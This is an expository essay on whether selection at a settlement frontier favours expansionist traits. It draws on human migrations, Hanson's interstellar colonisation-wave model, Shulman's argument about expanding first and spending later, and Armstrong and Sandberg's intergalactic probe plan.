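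The loss of individualists through emigration can accumulate at home over several generations. In the January 2019 version, Knudsen proposed that places with many emigrants moved towards collectivism, first because individualists had left and then because the remaining parents passed on their values. Knudsen (2017) wrote in *The making of New World individualism and Old World collectivism* that the emigrants brought individualism with them across the Atlantic.

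### What the American frontier did to its settlers

The historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued in 1893 that the frontier itself had made Americans individualistic. Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse tested this idea in *Frontier Culture* (Econometrica, 2020). They followed the line of settlement from 1790 to 1890 and counted the years each county was both near it and sparsely populated. Like Knudsen, they used unusual names for children as a sign of individualism in the past, and for the present day they used measures such as opposition to redistribution.

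Counties that spent longer on the frontier were more individualistic at the time and remain so today. Bazzi and his co-authors found evidence both that individualists were more likely to move to the frontier and that living there made people more individualistic. Comparing siblings' names helps separate the two effects, because only the names of children born after a family moved can reflect frontier life.

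Broadstreet's *On the Frontier Thesis*, a blog post by an economic historian, describes Turner's thesis as famous but outdated and notes that the paper drew attention from historians on Twitter. The result is harder to apply to space because the frontier was not empty. Censuses mostly left out the Native Americans who lived there, so some of what settlers learned may have come from taking land from other people.

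The persistence of frontier culture still bears on the fifth question in the opening section, whether a tendency lasts after the edge of settlement has moved on. Individualism outlasted the American frontier by more than a century. But individualism is not itself a tendency to expand, and a county whose residents dislike redistribution won't necessarily produce more settlers.

### Migrations that stopped

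People who expect humans to fill the galaxy often point out that they have already spread from Africa to every continent except Antarctica. In *Exponential Expansion*, the anthropologist Finney (1985) accepts that this record makes an attempt to colonise space likely. But after looking at individual migrations, he concludes, "No specific migration has ever gone unchecked." Natural barriers, a lack of new technology, fading motivation and opposition from people already living on the land have all helped to stop migrations.

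Finney's main example is Polynesia, where people in canoes settled one empty island after another. Some colonies failed, including those on Pitcairn and on rocky islets north of Hawaii. Others grew until they were crowded. Hawaii's population grew from perhaps a single canoe-load to more than 300,000, and by the time Captain Cook arrived in 1778, Hawaiians had apparently given up long voyages. A few societies, notably in the Marquesas, were still sending out canoes at the start of the 19th century.

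Finney wrote that Easter Islanders cut down their forests, fought one another and ran out of timber for ocean-going canoes. Some of this is out of date. In 2024, Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found no sign of a population collapse in ancient genomes from the island, and genetic studies have shown that Polynesians and Native Americans met before Europeans arrived. The loss of long-distance voyaging is less controversial.

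Polynesian history is evidence against the idea that repeated settlement breeds a lasting urge to expand. The Hawaiians' ancestors had gone through founder selection many times, because the settlers of each island had sailed from the previous one. If willingness to voyage were strongly heritable, many Hawaiians should have kept voyaging. Instead, the practice disappeared within a few centuries. Some island birds similarly lost flight, but Hawaiian voyaging probably ended because customs and opportunities changed rather than because of genetic change.

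China, by contrast, stopped because of a government decision. Between 1405 and 1435 the admiral Zheng He led fleets of scores of ships and tens of thousands of men across the Indian Ocean and as far as East Africa. The state then abandoned the voyages and let the ships rot, and by 1500 it had made it a capital offence to build a seagoing junk with more than two masts. Scholars dispute why, but China plainly had the technology to continue. The government could end the whole country's expansion because no part of the country could continue expanding without its support.

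Finney recognises a counterargument to his own examples, that a galactic wave could continue even if most colonies lost interest, so long as at least one kept founding others. The species best adapted to expansion would then inherit the galaxy. He considers this a thought experiment that may only reflect the optimism of a technological culture. The Polynesian record supports part of it, since the Marquesans were still voyaging after the Hawaiians had stopped. The record also shows that the remaining expansionists need somewhere to go and the means to get there, which the argument leaves out.

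### Choosing people for space

Most emigrants to America decided for themselves to go, whereas space agencies select their crews. NASA asks applicants for a technical degree, professional experience or flying hours, good health, and skills in leadership, teamwork and communication. In 2021 it selected ten candidates from more than 12,000 applicants.

If an agency ranked astronaut applicants on a single normally distributed trait and took the top one in 1,200, the selection intensity would be about 3.4. With a heritability of 0.3, the breeder's equation implies that children of two such astronauts would average about one standard deviation above the mean of all applicants. The real effect on any one trait would be smaller, because agencies select on many traits at once and measure them imperfectly.

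It is doubtful that the traits an agency would choose in settlers favor expansion. The agency would screen for people who can live together in a confined space, and a restless applicant eager to leave might well do badly. Patient settlers may prepare better and survive more often, which would help them take new ground, but they may also wait longer before founding a second settlement. Nobody can build a spacecraft alone, so a cooperative town is more likely to manage a launch, but its members may also be more willing to accept a decision not to launch.

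Volunteering separately affects who settles, and it may select in the opposite direction. If Knudsen's emigrants are a guide, people with weak ties to home would be more likely to apply, and the agency would then choose the most cooperative applicants. The settlers could therefore get on well with each other and not miss their extended families.

Cameron Smith, who teaches human evolution at Portland State University, expects this kind of crew selection to disappear. In Scientific American's *An Evolutionary Biologist Imagines the Future Traits of Space Colonists*, he predicts that settlers will be ordinary families, mostly farmers and construction workers at first. He sees no real need for genetic screening unless a colony has only a few hundred people. Many disorders involve several genes and depend on circumstances, and a colony needs genetic diversity so that a single disease can't kill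 everyone.

Several anthropologists have suggested about 500 people as the minimum for a healthy gene pool. Smith used to recommend 2,000 people for a ship on a voyage lasting generations, but now favours groups of about 1,000, ideally with ten groups flying together so that people can find partners outside their own. The number of settlers mattered in Quebec, where a few families settled Charlevoix and their descendants expanded rapidly into Saguenay. *Deciphering the genetic structure of the Quebec founder population using genealogies* reports that this changed how common certain genes and diseases were.

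### Isolation and dependence on Earth

Smith and the biologist Scott Solomon both expect natural selection to act strongly on settlers. Solomon (2020), in *Evolutionary lessons for an interplanetary future*, compares planets to the Galápagos Islands, where finches evolved different beaks because each island's birds were isolated. Bones would weaken over a lifetime in Mars's gravity, which is 38 per cent of Earth's. A woman with fragile bones might fracture her pelvis in childbirth, so selection would favour those born with denser bones. Radiation would also cause more mutations, some of which might help, such as those that produce new skin pigments.

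Smith expects most selection to act on embryos and infants. Habitats are cheaper to build if they hold air at low pressure, but low pressure and extra oxygen both interfere with embryo development. He also expects selection to favour people whose cells repair radiation damage well, and Martians to become lighter and slimmer. Solomon, also a biologist, agrees that bodies would change but emphasises heavier bones.

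The comparison with the Galápagos depends on isolation, and an early Mars settlement would have little of it. Earth would send parts, medicines and more people. Suppose that selection shifts a trait by R in each generation, and that a share m of each generation's parents are new arrivals who have not undergone that selection. If everyone mixes freely, the difference between settlers and arrivals stops growing when it reaches

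difference = R × (1 − m) ÷ m

If R is a tenth of a standard deviation and half the parents are new arrivals, the difference never exceeds 0.1 standard deviations. If only one parent in twenty is a new arrival, it can reach 1.9. A settlement that depends on Earth for people would therefore change much less than one that takes in no new arrivals, even with the same radiation and gravity.

A town that needs parts from Earth can't found another town unless Earth supplies that one too, so governments or companies on Earth would decide whether to build it. Differences in temperament among the settlers would therefore have little effect on who claimed new territory.

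### How many generations Mars would need

Human traits can change noticeably within a few generations. On Île aux Coudres, an island in the St Lawrence, a team led by Milot (2011) found that women's age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years, or nearly a year per generation. The team judged the change to be largely genetic and larger than chance would produce. This natural selection for early motherhood happened on a small island that people had already settled, so it did not require a settlement front.

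Smith's estimate for space is similar. He thinks bodily changes would be apparent after five generations of 30 years. He also makes a stronger claim, that new mutations could become universal in a Martian population of 2,000 within 300 years, or ten generations. That seems too fast for almost any mutation. A new mutation begins as one copy among 4,000, because each person carries two copies of most genes. For the mutation to make up all but one of those copies after ten generations, each copy of it would have to leave, on average, more than five times as many copies in the next generation as each copy of the original version.

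The same change would take about 91 generations, or 2,700 years, with the 20 per cent advantage that families had at the Quebec front. With that advantage, a variant that already had a frequency of 10 per cent would reach 50 per cent in about twelve generations, or 360 years. Early changes on Mars would therefore come mostly from variation that the founders brought.

None of the bodily changes that Smith and Solomon predict is a tendency to expand. Dense bones and efficient DNA repair would help people live on Mars, and radiation resistance might help them travel, but other adaptations could make it harder for them to leave. Solomon asks whether children born on Mars would have bones, muscles and hearts strong enough to visit Earth. If they didn't, they would also find it harder to settle other worlds with stronger gravity than Mars.

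Selection for expansion would need a series of new settlements, which five generations in one Martian town do not provide. Mars has plenty of vacant ground for later towns, but unlike settlers on free farmland in Quebec, every new family would need a pressurised habitat before it needed a field. Life at the edge might therefore delay marriage instead of bringing it forward. In the opening section's example, the fast type needed thirteen steps to become the majority at the edge. If each town took a generation to found the next, that would take almost four centuries.

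Culture could change considerably in that time. The Scandinavians who settled Iceland kept their gods and language but soon replaced rye and oats with meat and preserved food. Smith expects language and customs to diverge faster than bodies, and thinks several centuries are enough for new cultures to arise with different basic beliefs about how to live. The beliefs that led the first settlers to leave Earth might not survive thirteen steps.

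## Hanson's model of an interstellar colonisation wave

Hanson concluded that once a colonisation wave has spread for long enough, the colonists at its leading edge should value mainly whatever keeps them there. In the 1980s, some astronomers who wrote about settling other stars had expected almost the opposite, that selection would favour restraint. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive the limits of their home systems, so the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves before they colonised much. Hanson quotes all three in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* and considers such views intuition rather than social theory.

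Many models of settlement can't be used to decide between these views, because all the colonies in them behave alike. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), for example, each settled system becomes identical to the first and launches probes on the same schedule, so there is no variation for selection to act on. In Hanson's model, colonists can choose how long to wait before launching seeds, how many to launch, how fast and far the seeds fly, and how tough to build them.

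### What the model assumes

Hanson calls any place with usable resources, such as a star system, an oasis, because nearly empty space separates it from others. The 1998 model rests on six main assumptions:

- Colonists have varied goals, or goals that can change, so some of them will try faster strategies.
- Colonies are independent enough to act on their goals.
- Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each oasis goes to whoever lands first.
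- Nothing travels faster than light. This also makes property rights hard to enforce against seeds that already move at a good fraction of that speed.
- Technology has stopped improving, and every colony has the same technology.
- The wave has been spreading for long enough, and started far enough from any rival wave, for selection to determine how colonists at the edge behave.

To simplify, Hanson also assumes that all oases are alike at first, that seeds fly past many of them before landing, and that a seed that finds its target occupied is too weak to try another.

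### Why the edge moves as fast as it can

The model's central quantity is G, the average number of seeds from one colony that arrive at the next place:

G = R ÷ (C × A)

R is the resources that a colony has after growing for s years, once it has paid for its launch equipment. C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey on average. If seeds travel a distance x at speed v, a whole generation takes

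T = s + x/v

years, ignoring the time a seed needs to stop. The lineage therefore advances at an average speed of x/T.

Suppose that G is 2 for every colony at the edge. Any one of them could launch a little earlier, or aim a little further, and still have more than one seed arrive. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. Others could do the same to them, until nobody had any surplus left to trade for speed. A lineage that went further still and let G fall below 1 would shrink with every generation and die out. A stable leading edge therefore consists of colonists who

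maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

and at the maximum G is exactly 1. Whether a colony launches ten seeds or ten trillion, only one of them founds a new colony on average.

This holds for a flat front. A round front has more oases to fill as it grows, so near home G must be somewhat above 1 and colonists move more slowly. With hops of 30 light years, G would have to be about 1.21 at 300 light years from home, but only 1.006 at 10,000.

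### A worked example

Suppose that a colony can launch (s/100)³ seeds after s years: one after a century, eight after two centuries and 27 after three. The share of seeds that survive falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 10 light years, and seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light. Then

G = (s/100)³ × e^(−x/10)

Setting G to 1 gives the longest hop a colony can make, x = 30 × ln(s/100). Every light year takes ten years to fly, so the fastest lineage is the one that covers the most distance per year of waiting.

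The best wait is 272 years, which allows a hop of 30 light years, or 0.11 light years per year of waiting. Before then, each extra year adds more than this average to the hop, and afterwards it adds less. At 272 years the colony launches about 20 seeds, of which one survives. The wait and the 300-year flight take 572 years in total, so the wave moves at 0.0525 times the speed of light (0.0525c).

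Suppose another lineage spends half its resources on something else, such as observatories. To launch 20 seeds it needs the resources for 40, which takes about 342 years. The table compares these two lineages, and a third that spends only 1 per cent on other things, when the first has travelled 10,000 light years.

| Share spent on other ends | Wait | Speed | Distance reached | Delay in reaching 10,000 light years |
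|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 272 years | 0.0525c | 10,000 light years | None |
| 1% | 273 years | 0.0524c (0.16% slower) | 9,984 light years | About 300 years |
| 50% | 342 years | 0.0467c (11% slower) | 8,900 light years | About 23,600 years |

The 1 per cent spenders are only about half a hop behind.

Measuring only how far a lineage falls behind understates the selection against it. A lineage that spends 1 per cent of its resources on other ends can keep up with the first lineage by following the same timetable, but 1 per cent fewer of its seeds arrive in each generation. If the two started with equal numbers, the first lineage would outnumber it 28 to one at the edge after 333 hops, or 10,000 light years. A lineage that spent half its resources on other ends and kept to the timetable would be outnumbered a thousand to one after ten hops. To remain at least half as numerous as the first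 lineage after 10,000 light years, a lineage could spend no more than about 0.2 per cent of its resources on other ends.

The penalty also depends on how fast colonies are growing when they launch. Here resources double between years 272 and 342, so the half-spenders wait only 70 years longer per generation. If resources grew in proportion to time, the first lineage would still do best to wait 272 years, but the half-spenders would have to wait 544, and their wave would be 42 per cent slower.

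All of this assumes that a lineage spends the same share in every generation. Carl Shulman replied to Hanson that colonists with other goals could expand first and spend later.

### When to launch, and how tough to make a seed

Hanson proves that if seeds face the same danger in every light year of flight, colonists at the edge won't launch until their colony's percentage growth rate has begun to fall. In the example, it falls from 3 per cent a year at the end of the first century to 1.1 per cent at launch. If it stayed at 3 per cent, each extra year would add the same amount to the hop, and a colony would always gain by waiting longer.

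Economic growth on Earth has so far tended to speed up. Hanson tentatively concludes that if the first colonists behaved like those that selection would later favour, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until growth had begun to slow. But the first colonists will not have been through selection at the edge of the wave, and they may leave for different reasons.

In Hanson's model, a seed's toughness, which he calls hardness, is extremely valuable. A seed that is twice as hard can travel twice as far with the same chance of survival. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, one in a million survives when the seeds are twice as hard, so a colony could spend a million times the resources on each. In general, doubling the hardness reduces the number of seeds needed for one to survive, on average, from A to the square root of A.

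The premium is smaller in the worked example, because one seed in 20 survives. Over the same 30 light years, about 4.5 seeds of double hardness would produce as many survivors on average as 20 ordinary ones. If each harder seed took only twice the resources to make, the best plan would be to wait 342 years and fly 60 light years, and the wave would speed up from 0.0525c to 0.064c. Selection at the edge could therefore favour lineages that put a lot of effort into engineering over those that simply hurry.

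### Falling behind

Some seeds arrive late or land short, and their descendants find that other colonists have already taken many of the oases ahead. Hanson writes Q for the chance that a target is still empty, and U for the value that a colonist places on landing at a given place and time. Each colony then chooses its wait, distance, speed and hardness to make the following as large as possible:

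G × Q × U(at the next landing)

In the worked example, a lineage that finds half its targets occupied needs two arrivals for every new colony. This puts it in the same position as the half-spenders, even though it spends nothing on other ends. It then falls further behind and finds still more oases occupied. Hanson shows that later generations generally stay longer at each oasis, deliver more seeds, and increase in number while falling behind.

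Hanson assumes that these colonists keep the goals of ancestors who were selected at the edge of the wave, so they still want to be there. They will wait any length of time for an investment whose returns keep pace with the wave, but they won't settle an oasis where growth is too slow, so some oases remain empty. Colonists left behind at an old oasis want to leave as soon as possible if launching seeds has used up the best local resources. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

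Hanson used this model to explain why a wave might already have passed our solar system without leaving obvious traces. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that matter around each intercepted less than 1 per cent of its light, although one might expect an advanced civilisation to use much more. Hanson suggested that collecting all that light is too slow an investment for colonists trying to expand quickly. The hypothesis also predicts a distant wall of new settlement, a local shortage of the resources that allow fast growth, and perhaps debris from failed seeds. Nobody had observed these when Hanson wrote, and the unused starlight is equally easy to explain if no colonists ever came.

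### Life at the edge, and staying behind

Hanson's 2008 chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, applies the model to humanity's descendants a million years from now. Their seeds might range in size from a pollen grain to a battleship, and might contain one mind or the information to build trillions, but Hanson does not expect giant starships with human crews. Colonists at the edge would have the best technology possible but few luxuries, and would live much as most wild animals and subsistence farmers have lived. Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in such lives, and says he is neither recommending this future nor warning against it.

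Colonists at the very edge would all behave alike, since there is only one fastest way to advance. Those slightly behind would take more risks. A seed flying at a middling speed would certainly stay behind, so they would prefer a gamble that might put them back in front or set them back further.

The chapter's section on staying behind changes the wildfire picture considerably. A lineage can keep up with the edge for a long time even if its colonies far behind occasionally leave a tiny part of their resources to people who stay behind. The lineage loses even less this way than the 1 per cent in the worked example, because a colony far behind had little chance of sending a descendant back to the front anyway. The few who stay can build up their oasis and then settle the deserted ones nearby. Regions behind the edge would soon fill with colonists who were no longer trying to reach it.

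Hanson believes that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with fewer resources than invaders would need to attack it, so the first people to stay could keep their territory. Selection at the edge works only weakly against staying, so it gives little basis for predicting what those who stay would want. Hanson calls their behaviour "somewhat arbitrary". If Hanson is right about this, the model is much better at predicting how the frontier behaves than how most descendants live, since most of them will eventually be far behind it.

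Cane toads became less dispersive after the invasion front had passed, but they are only a partial parallel to Hanson's model, because Hanson leaves open how selection would act among colonies that stay put.

### Would colonists use up their oases?

Selection at the edge of the wave depends only on what a colony does before its seeds leave. In the worked example, they leave after 272 years, though the star might shine for billions of years more. If a method of mining produced 1 per cent more seeds by then but ruined the system afterwards, the lineages that used it would spread. Hanson therefore expects colonies at the edge to grow as fast as they can and neglect what happens to the system later. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) also predicts heavy use of resources if one civilisation releases several competing kinds of expanding probe, though it does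 not model the competition.

Starling and Forgan (2013), in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, simulated a related choice. They gave each civilisation in a mock galaxy a score from −1, for one that sustains its home planet, to +1, for a "parasite" that exploits it. Parasites were more likely to destroy themselves early. When no civilisation could leave its own planetary system, extreme sustainers outnumbered extreme parasites by about five to one.

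Starling and Forgan then let parasites colonise other stars. At a top speed of one hundred-thousandth of the speed of light, the peak number of parasites roughly doubled. At ten times that speed, parasites were the most common type, and at a hundred times they dominated, while the peak number of sustainers fell to a third. The second of these speeds is only about twice that of Voyager 1, but Starling and Forgan doubted that rockets could carry colonists even that fast, so they expected sustainers to prevail. The wave in the worked example moves about 500 times faster than that second speed.

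The simulation is weak support for Hanson, because its assumptions produce much of the result. Only parasites could travel between stars, and the worst parasites flew fastest. New colonies never launched ships, so there was no leading edge at which selection could build up over generations. The simulation compared separate civilisations with fixed strategies, which is closer to selection between civilisations than within one.

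*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that sustainable colonies would fill the galaxy sooner, because they last longer and can keep launching ships. Even one ship from each colony every 10,000 years would be enough. This is compatible with Hanson's claim, because seeds that a colony launches centuries after its first batch help to fill the gaps behind the front but won't catch up with it.

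Another objection is that growing colonies would exhaust their resources before they could spread far. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a "light cage" model in which a civilisation collapses within 8,000 years and gets no further than 300 light years, even at nearly the speed of light. It collapses because a population growing by a fixed percentage eventually outgrows any territory that expands at a limited speed. But this applies to a civilisation whose total population must keep growing. The leading edge in Hanson's model doesn't need such growth, because deaths in flight cancel the growth at each oasis. Colonies at the edge could carry on if the regions behind them collapsed, provided they didn't depend on those regions.

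### Slower waves with other goals

Hanson estimated in 2008 that the chapter's assumptions have at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. This estimate is consistent with thinking that the model will probably not describe anybody.

In 1998, Hanson thought the most serious gap in his model might be its neglect of slower waves. Colonists with different goals could follow the first wave and use whatever grew too slowly to interest the first colonists. They might come from the same home system, or descend from first-wave colonists whose goals had changed. Hanson suggested that a second wave from the same origin could reasonably be ignored if it moved at much less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, because the volume a wave covers rises with the cube of its speed, and 0.79 cubed is about a half.

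By that test, the half-spenders in the worked example matter a great deal. They move at 89 per cent of the fastest lineage's speed, so they would have covered 70 per cent of the volume. A lineage could spend nearly three quarters of its resources on other goals and still cover half the volume.

The first wave takes the best oases but may not keep the territory it crosses. If its colonists always move on, they leave stripped, undefended systems to those who follow. If some stay, later arrivals face defenders, who may no longer want to expand. Either way, colonists who don't put the race to expand first could end up with much of the territory.

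### Goals that drift

The model also depends on colonies passing on their goals. Bainbridge's *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984) modelled interstellar colonies whose cultures changed at random, mainly in matters of little practical value to their members. The resulting civilisations had irregular shapes, left habitable worlds close to home empty and expanded more slowly than models without drift would suggest. Hanson cites the simulation as evidence that selection effects can appear even over fairly small distances. Its random changes also illustrate the variation that selection requires.

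In a 2005 paper, Claudius Gros dropped the assumption that colonies inherit all the characteristics of an expanding civilisation. He concluded that a stable population of expanding civilisations could exist in the galaxy without filling it. Gilster (2005), in *On Expansion into the Galaxy*, points out that Gros did not have to assume that every civilisation eventually stops expanding.

In the worked example, a colony that loses interest in expansion has the same effect on the wave as a seed lost in flight. If one new colony in ten never launched anything, the others would have to wait about ten years longer, and the wave would be 1.7 per cent slower. Loss of interest stops the wave only if colonies can't produce enough extra seeds to make up for it.

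Drift towards small luxuries is harder for selection to prevent. Suppose that one daughter colony in fifty takes up a new habit, and that its descendants never give it up. If the habit uses half their resources, selection keeps it to about 4 per cent of the colonies at the edge. If it uses only 1 per cent, the habit arises faster than selection removes it, and eventually nearly every colony has it. Colonists at the edge might therefore have some goals besides expansion even after a very long race, as long as those goals used few resources.

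Hanson has since written about a similar problem on Earth in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. He argues that norms shared by a whole culture improve mainly through competition between cultures, and that the world now has faster drift, weaker selection and less cultural variety than it had centuries ago. A wave of isolated colonies could restore both variety and competition. But if all the colonists left from one uniform culture, the colonies would at first differ too little for selection to have much effect.

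The goals that drive colonists to expand need not arise through gradual selection. In 2008, Hanson suggested that a few early colonists might want to win the race whatever it took, and work out how to do it. After enough generations of competition, their descendants could take over the leading edge of the wave without changing their goals. Those goals would still have to be passed on intact, but nobody would need to acquire them by chance.

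### Coordination and shared disasters

Hanson accepts that a government could make the wave as slow as it liked by giving every colonist the same goals and suppressing any deviation. But he expects central control to fail once enough varied colonists are far away and moving fast, so control would have to begin early.

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, considers Hanson's scenario almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansionism, and thinks that knowing about it so early gives us a reason to avoid it. That is a good argument for coordination, but foreseeing a bad outcome does not prevent it if any colony that holds back loses its place to others.

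Cooperation could also make the race more intense. Hanson describes "threads" of related colonies along one path through the wave, whose members would avoid aiming seeds at the same oases and would keep outsiders away. Threads that cooperated well would waste fewer seeds and gradually take over more of the front. Selection could then favour generosity towards relatives without making the colonists less expansionist.

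The colonists in Hanson's model care only about average outcomes. This makes sense if seeds fail independently, because losses in one place balance successes in another. It makes less sense for disasters that strike many seeds at once, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with another civilisation's wave. Hanson's later work on "grabby" civilisations addresses such encounters between civilisations.

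Suppose that a strategy produces 1.2 surviving daughters per colony in nine generations out of ten and none in the tenth, an average of 1.08. If the bad generations come at different times for different colonies, the lineage grows. If they hit every colony at once, the lineage has only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 30 generations. A more cautious lineage might outlast it despite a lower average. In 2008 Hanson accepted that colonists might tolerate such shared risks less, but his 1998 model leaves them out.

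### Better ships and longer voyages

The assumption that technology has stopped improving is plausible after a million years of research, but not when a wave begins. The first lineage in the worked example takes about 190,600 years to travel 10,000 light years. If a new design made the wave 1 per cent faster, it would save about 1,900 years, so colonists who stayed at home for a thousand years to develop it would still arrive first. *Space races* gives the general rule that a delay is worthwhile if the faster journey saves more time than the delay takes.

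Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculated that if spacecraft keep improving at roughly the historical rate, such waiting stops being worthwhile once a flight would take about 20 years or less. The flights in the worked example take 300 years, so early in a wave, waiting might be a better way to reach the edge than leaving immediately.

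The model also depends on fairly short hops. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross even a million light years in one voyage. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilisation that already spans many stars could fairly easily launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe.

If survival in the worked example fell by a factor of e every 10,000 light years instead of every 10, the best wait would still be 272 years, but each hop would be 30,000 light years. The wave would cross the Milky Way in three or four generations. The lineage that spent 1 per cent of its resources on goals other than expansion would finish with about 97 per cent as many colonies at the edge as the lineage that spent nothing on them.

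## Shulman's two civilisations: expanding first and spending later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman asked how much settlers who wanted something other than territory would lose because of Hanson's race. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare, or even produce misery. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek for flourishing) want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives.

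Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts. They could behave like Locusts until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start spending on welfare. If the two civilisations split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result would be half as good, by Eudaimonian standards, as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

### What a goal weighs

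Shulman assumes that both civilisations send self-replicating probes run by AI. Such a probe needs software, star charts and a technical library, which might fill many exabytes. He supposes that instructions to produce welfare at the end would add a gigabyte for every exabyte, or one part in a billion. Engines, shielding and factories weigh far more than memory, so he puts the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind the Locusts after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

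The arithmetic is right. A trillionth of ten billion light years is a hundredth of a light year, which light crosses in less than four days.

The trillionth is a guess, but figures from Armstrong and Sandberg support it. They think a replicator, the part of a probe that copies itself on arrival, could weigh as little as 30 grams. DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, so a gigabyte would weigh about nine trillionths of a gram, or a third of a trillionth of the replicator's mass. The effect on speed is smaller still. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, adding a trillionth to a probe's mass while keeping the launch energy fixed slows it by only about a 57th of a trillionth.

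One reader objected that "maximise welfare" may have no short description. Shulman replied that choosing the goal is a separate problem from storing it. The instructions could instead tell the probes to obey later orders, which would travel behind the frontier. The probes would then need a reliable way to recognise genuine orders.

Shulman argues that chance would affect arrival times far more than a four-day lag, because distances between stars vary and probes run into meteorites and supernova radiation. The lag would be fatal if the Locusts arrived everywhere four days earlier, but if each side's arrival times varied with a standard deviation of a century, it would reduce the Eudaimonians' chance of winning a given star only from 50 per cent to about 49.997. The loss would also stay small over many generations. After a billion hops of ten light years, each with one part in a trillion fewer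 successful seeds, the Eudaimonians would have 0.1 per cent fewer colonies than the Locusts.

### A universe with an edge

If empty territory went on forever, any penalty to expansion speed would eventually leave a civilisation too far behind. In Shulman's example, after a journey of a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind the Locusts, who would long since have surrounded them.

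The expansion of space rules this out. Distant galaxies recede faster than nearby ones, and beyond a certain distance no probe launched today can catch them. *Space races* puts that limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light years, measured to where galaxies are now. If the two civilisations start ten light years apart, the Eudaimonians' lag wouldn't exceed that gap until both had travelled ten trillion light years, about 650 times the limit.

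The goals also have to stay unchanged during the journey. Shulman thinks computers could preserve them much better than living things can, because computers can compare spare copies and use error-correcting codes. If he is wrong, some Eudaimonian probes will become more like Locusts along the way.

### Selection on behaviour but not on final goals

Eudaimonians who launch equally good seeds on the Locusts' schedule neither gain nor lose ground at the leading edge, like the observatory builders in the opening section. Selection would still be severe on any lineage that slowed down. As a result, everyone at the edge would expand like a Locust, but Locust goals would not become any more common.

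This leaves Hanson's predictions about behaviour at the frontier largely intact, but undermines the further inference that settlers there must value expansion for its own sake.

Expanding first doesn't serve every goal. Someone who wants one pleasant planet has no use for a billion galaxies, and someone who cares much more about this century than the next won't postpone spending. Selection would remove both from the edge of settlement, leaving patient agents whose goals always benefit from more resources. That class is much wider than Locusts, but it still leaves out many human goals.

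The outcome also depends on the starting mix. If Eudaimonians launched one probe in a hundred, expanding at full speed would preserve their 1 per cent share but not increase it. In a comment on Shulman's argument, Hanson similarly agreed that a group controlling much of the initial frontier could end up with much of the resources not burned in the race, if it competed as aggressively as everyone else at first. But he thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience.

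Any one colony may need only modest patience. In the worked example from Hanson's model, a colony launches its seeds after 272 years, while a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. A colony that spent its first thousand years on expansion would lose a ten-millionth of its star's lifetime. It would need much more patience only if it could keep helping the frontier after its own seeds had left.

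### When to stop

Colonies behind the frontier could keep helping the expansion for a very long time by launching more seeds, or by building huge telescopes and sending advice to the probes ahead. Shulman expects Eudaimonians to do this too at first, since it would increase the resources they could later turn into good lives. He says Locusts would, for example, take apart whole solar systems for a one in ten trillion chance of getting a seed to the frontier.

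A Eudaimonian colony could weigh that chance against what it would win. If success would secure a supercluster of 10¹⁵ stars, burning one system gains a hundred systems on average. If only one galaxy of 10¹⁰ stars is left to claim, burning one gains a thousandth of a system, so the colony should stop burning them. Locusts would continue because they have no other use for the systems. They might therefore take slightly more of the last galaxies, but Eudaimonians would keep far more of what they already held.

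The colony would have to make this comparison with old information, because a colony a billion light years behind the frontier sees it as it was at least a billion years ago. Stopping too early could lose territory permanently. Stopping a few thousand years too late wastes little if the colony has only delayed using its star, but a great deal if it has been burning the star as fuel.

### Flying straight to other galaxies

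Hanson's settlers move outwards in short hops, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching probes from one solar system directly at every galaxy within reach. Once a probe is coasting, a distant galaxy is hardly more difficult to reach than a near one, apart from the longer wait and the greater risk of hitting dust.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines first take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Because the collectors power further mining, this takes only 31 years. Fixed launchers then fire the probes, which carry rockets only for slowing down. The plan allows 40 probes per galaxy at the highest speed and two at the lower speeds, so that at least one should arrive.

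| Rocket for slowing down | Speed | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the energy, 30-gram replicator | Time to collect the energy, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The times hold only if the swarm devotes its whole output to the launches. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper limit for a replicator's mass, based on a 1980 design, so even their pessimistic case takes little time by cosmic standards. They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, reaching beyond our local group of galaxies would be difficult.

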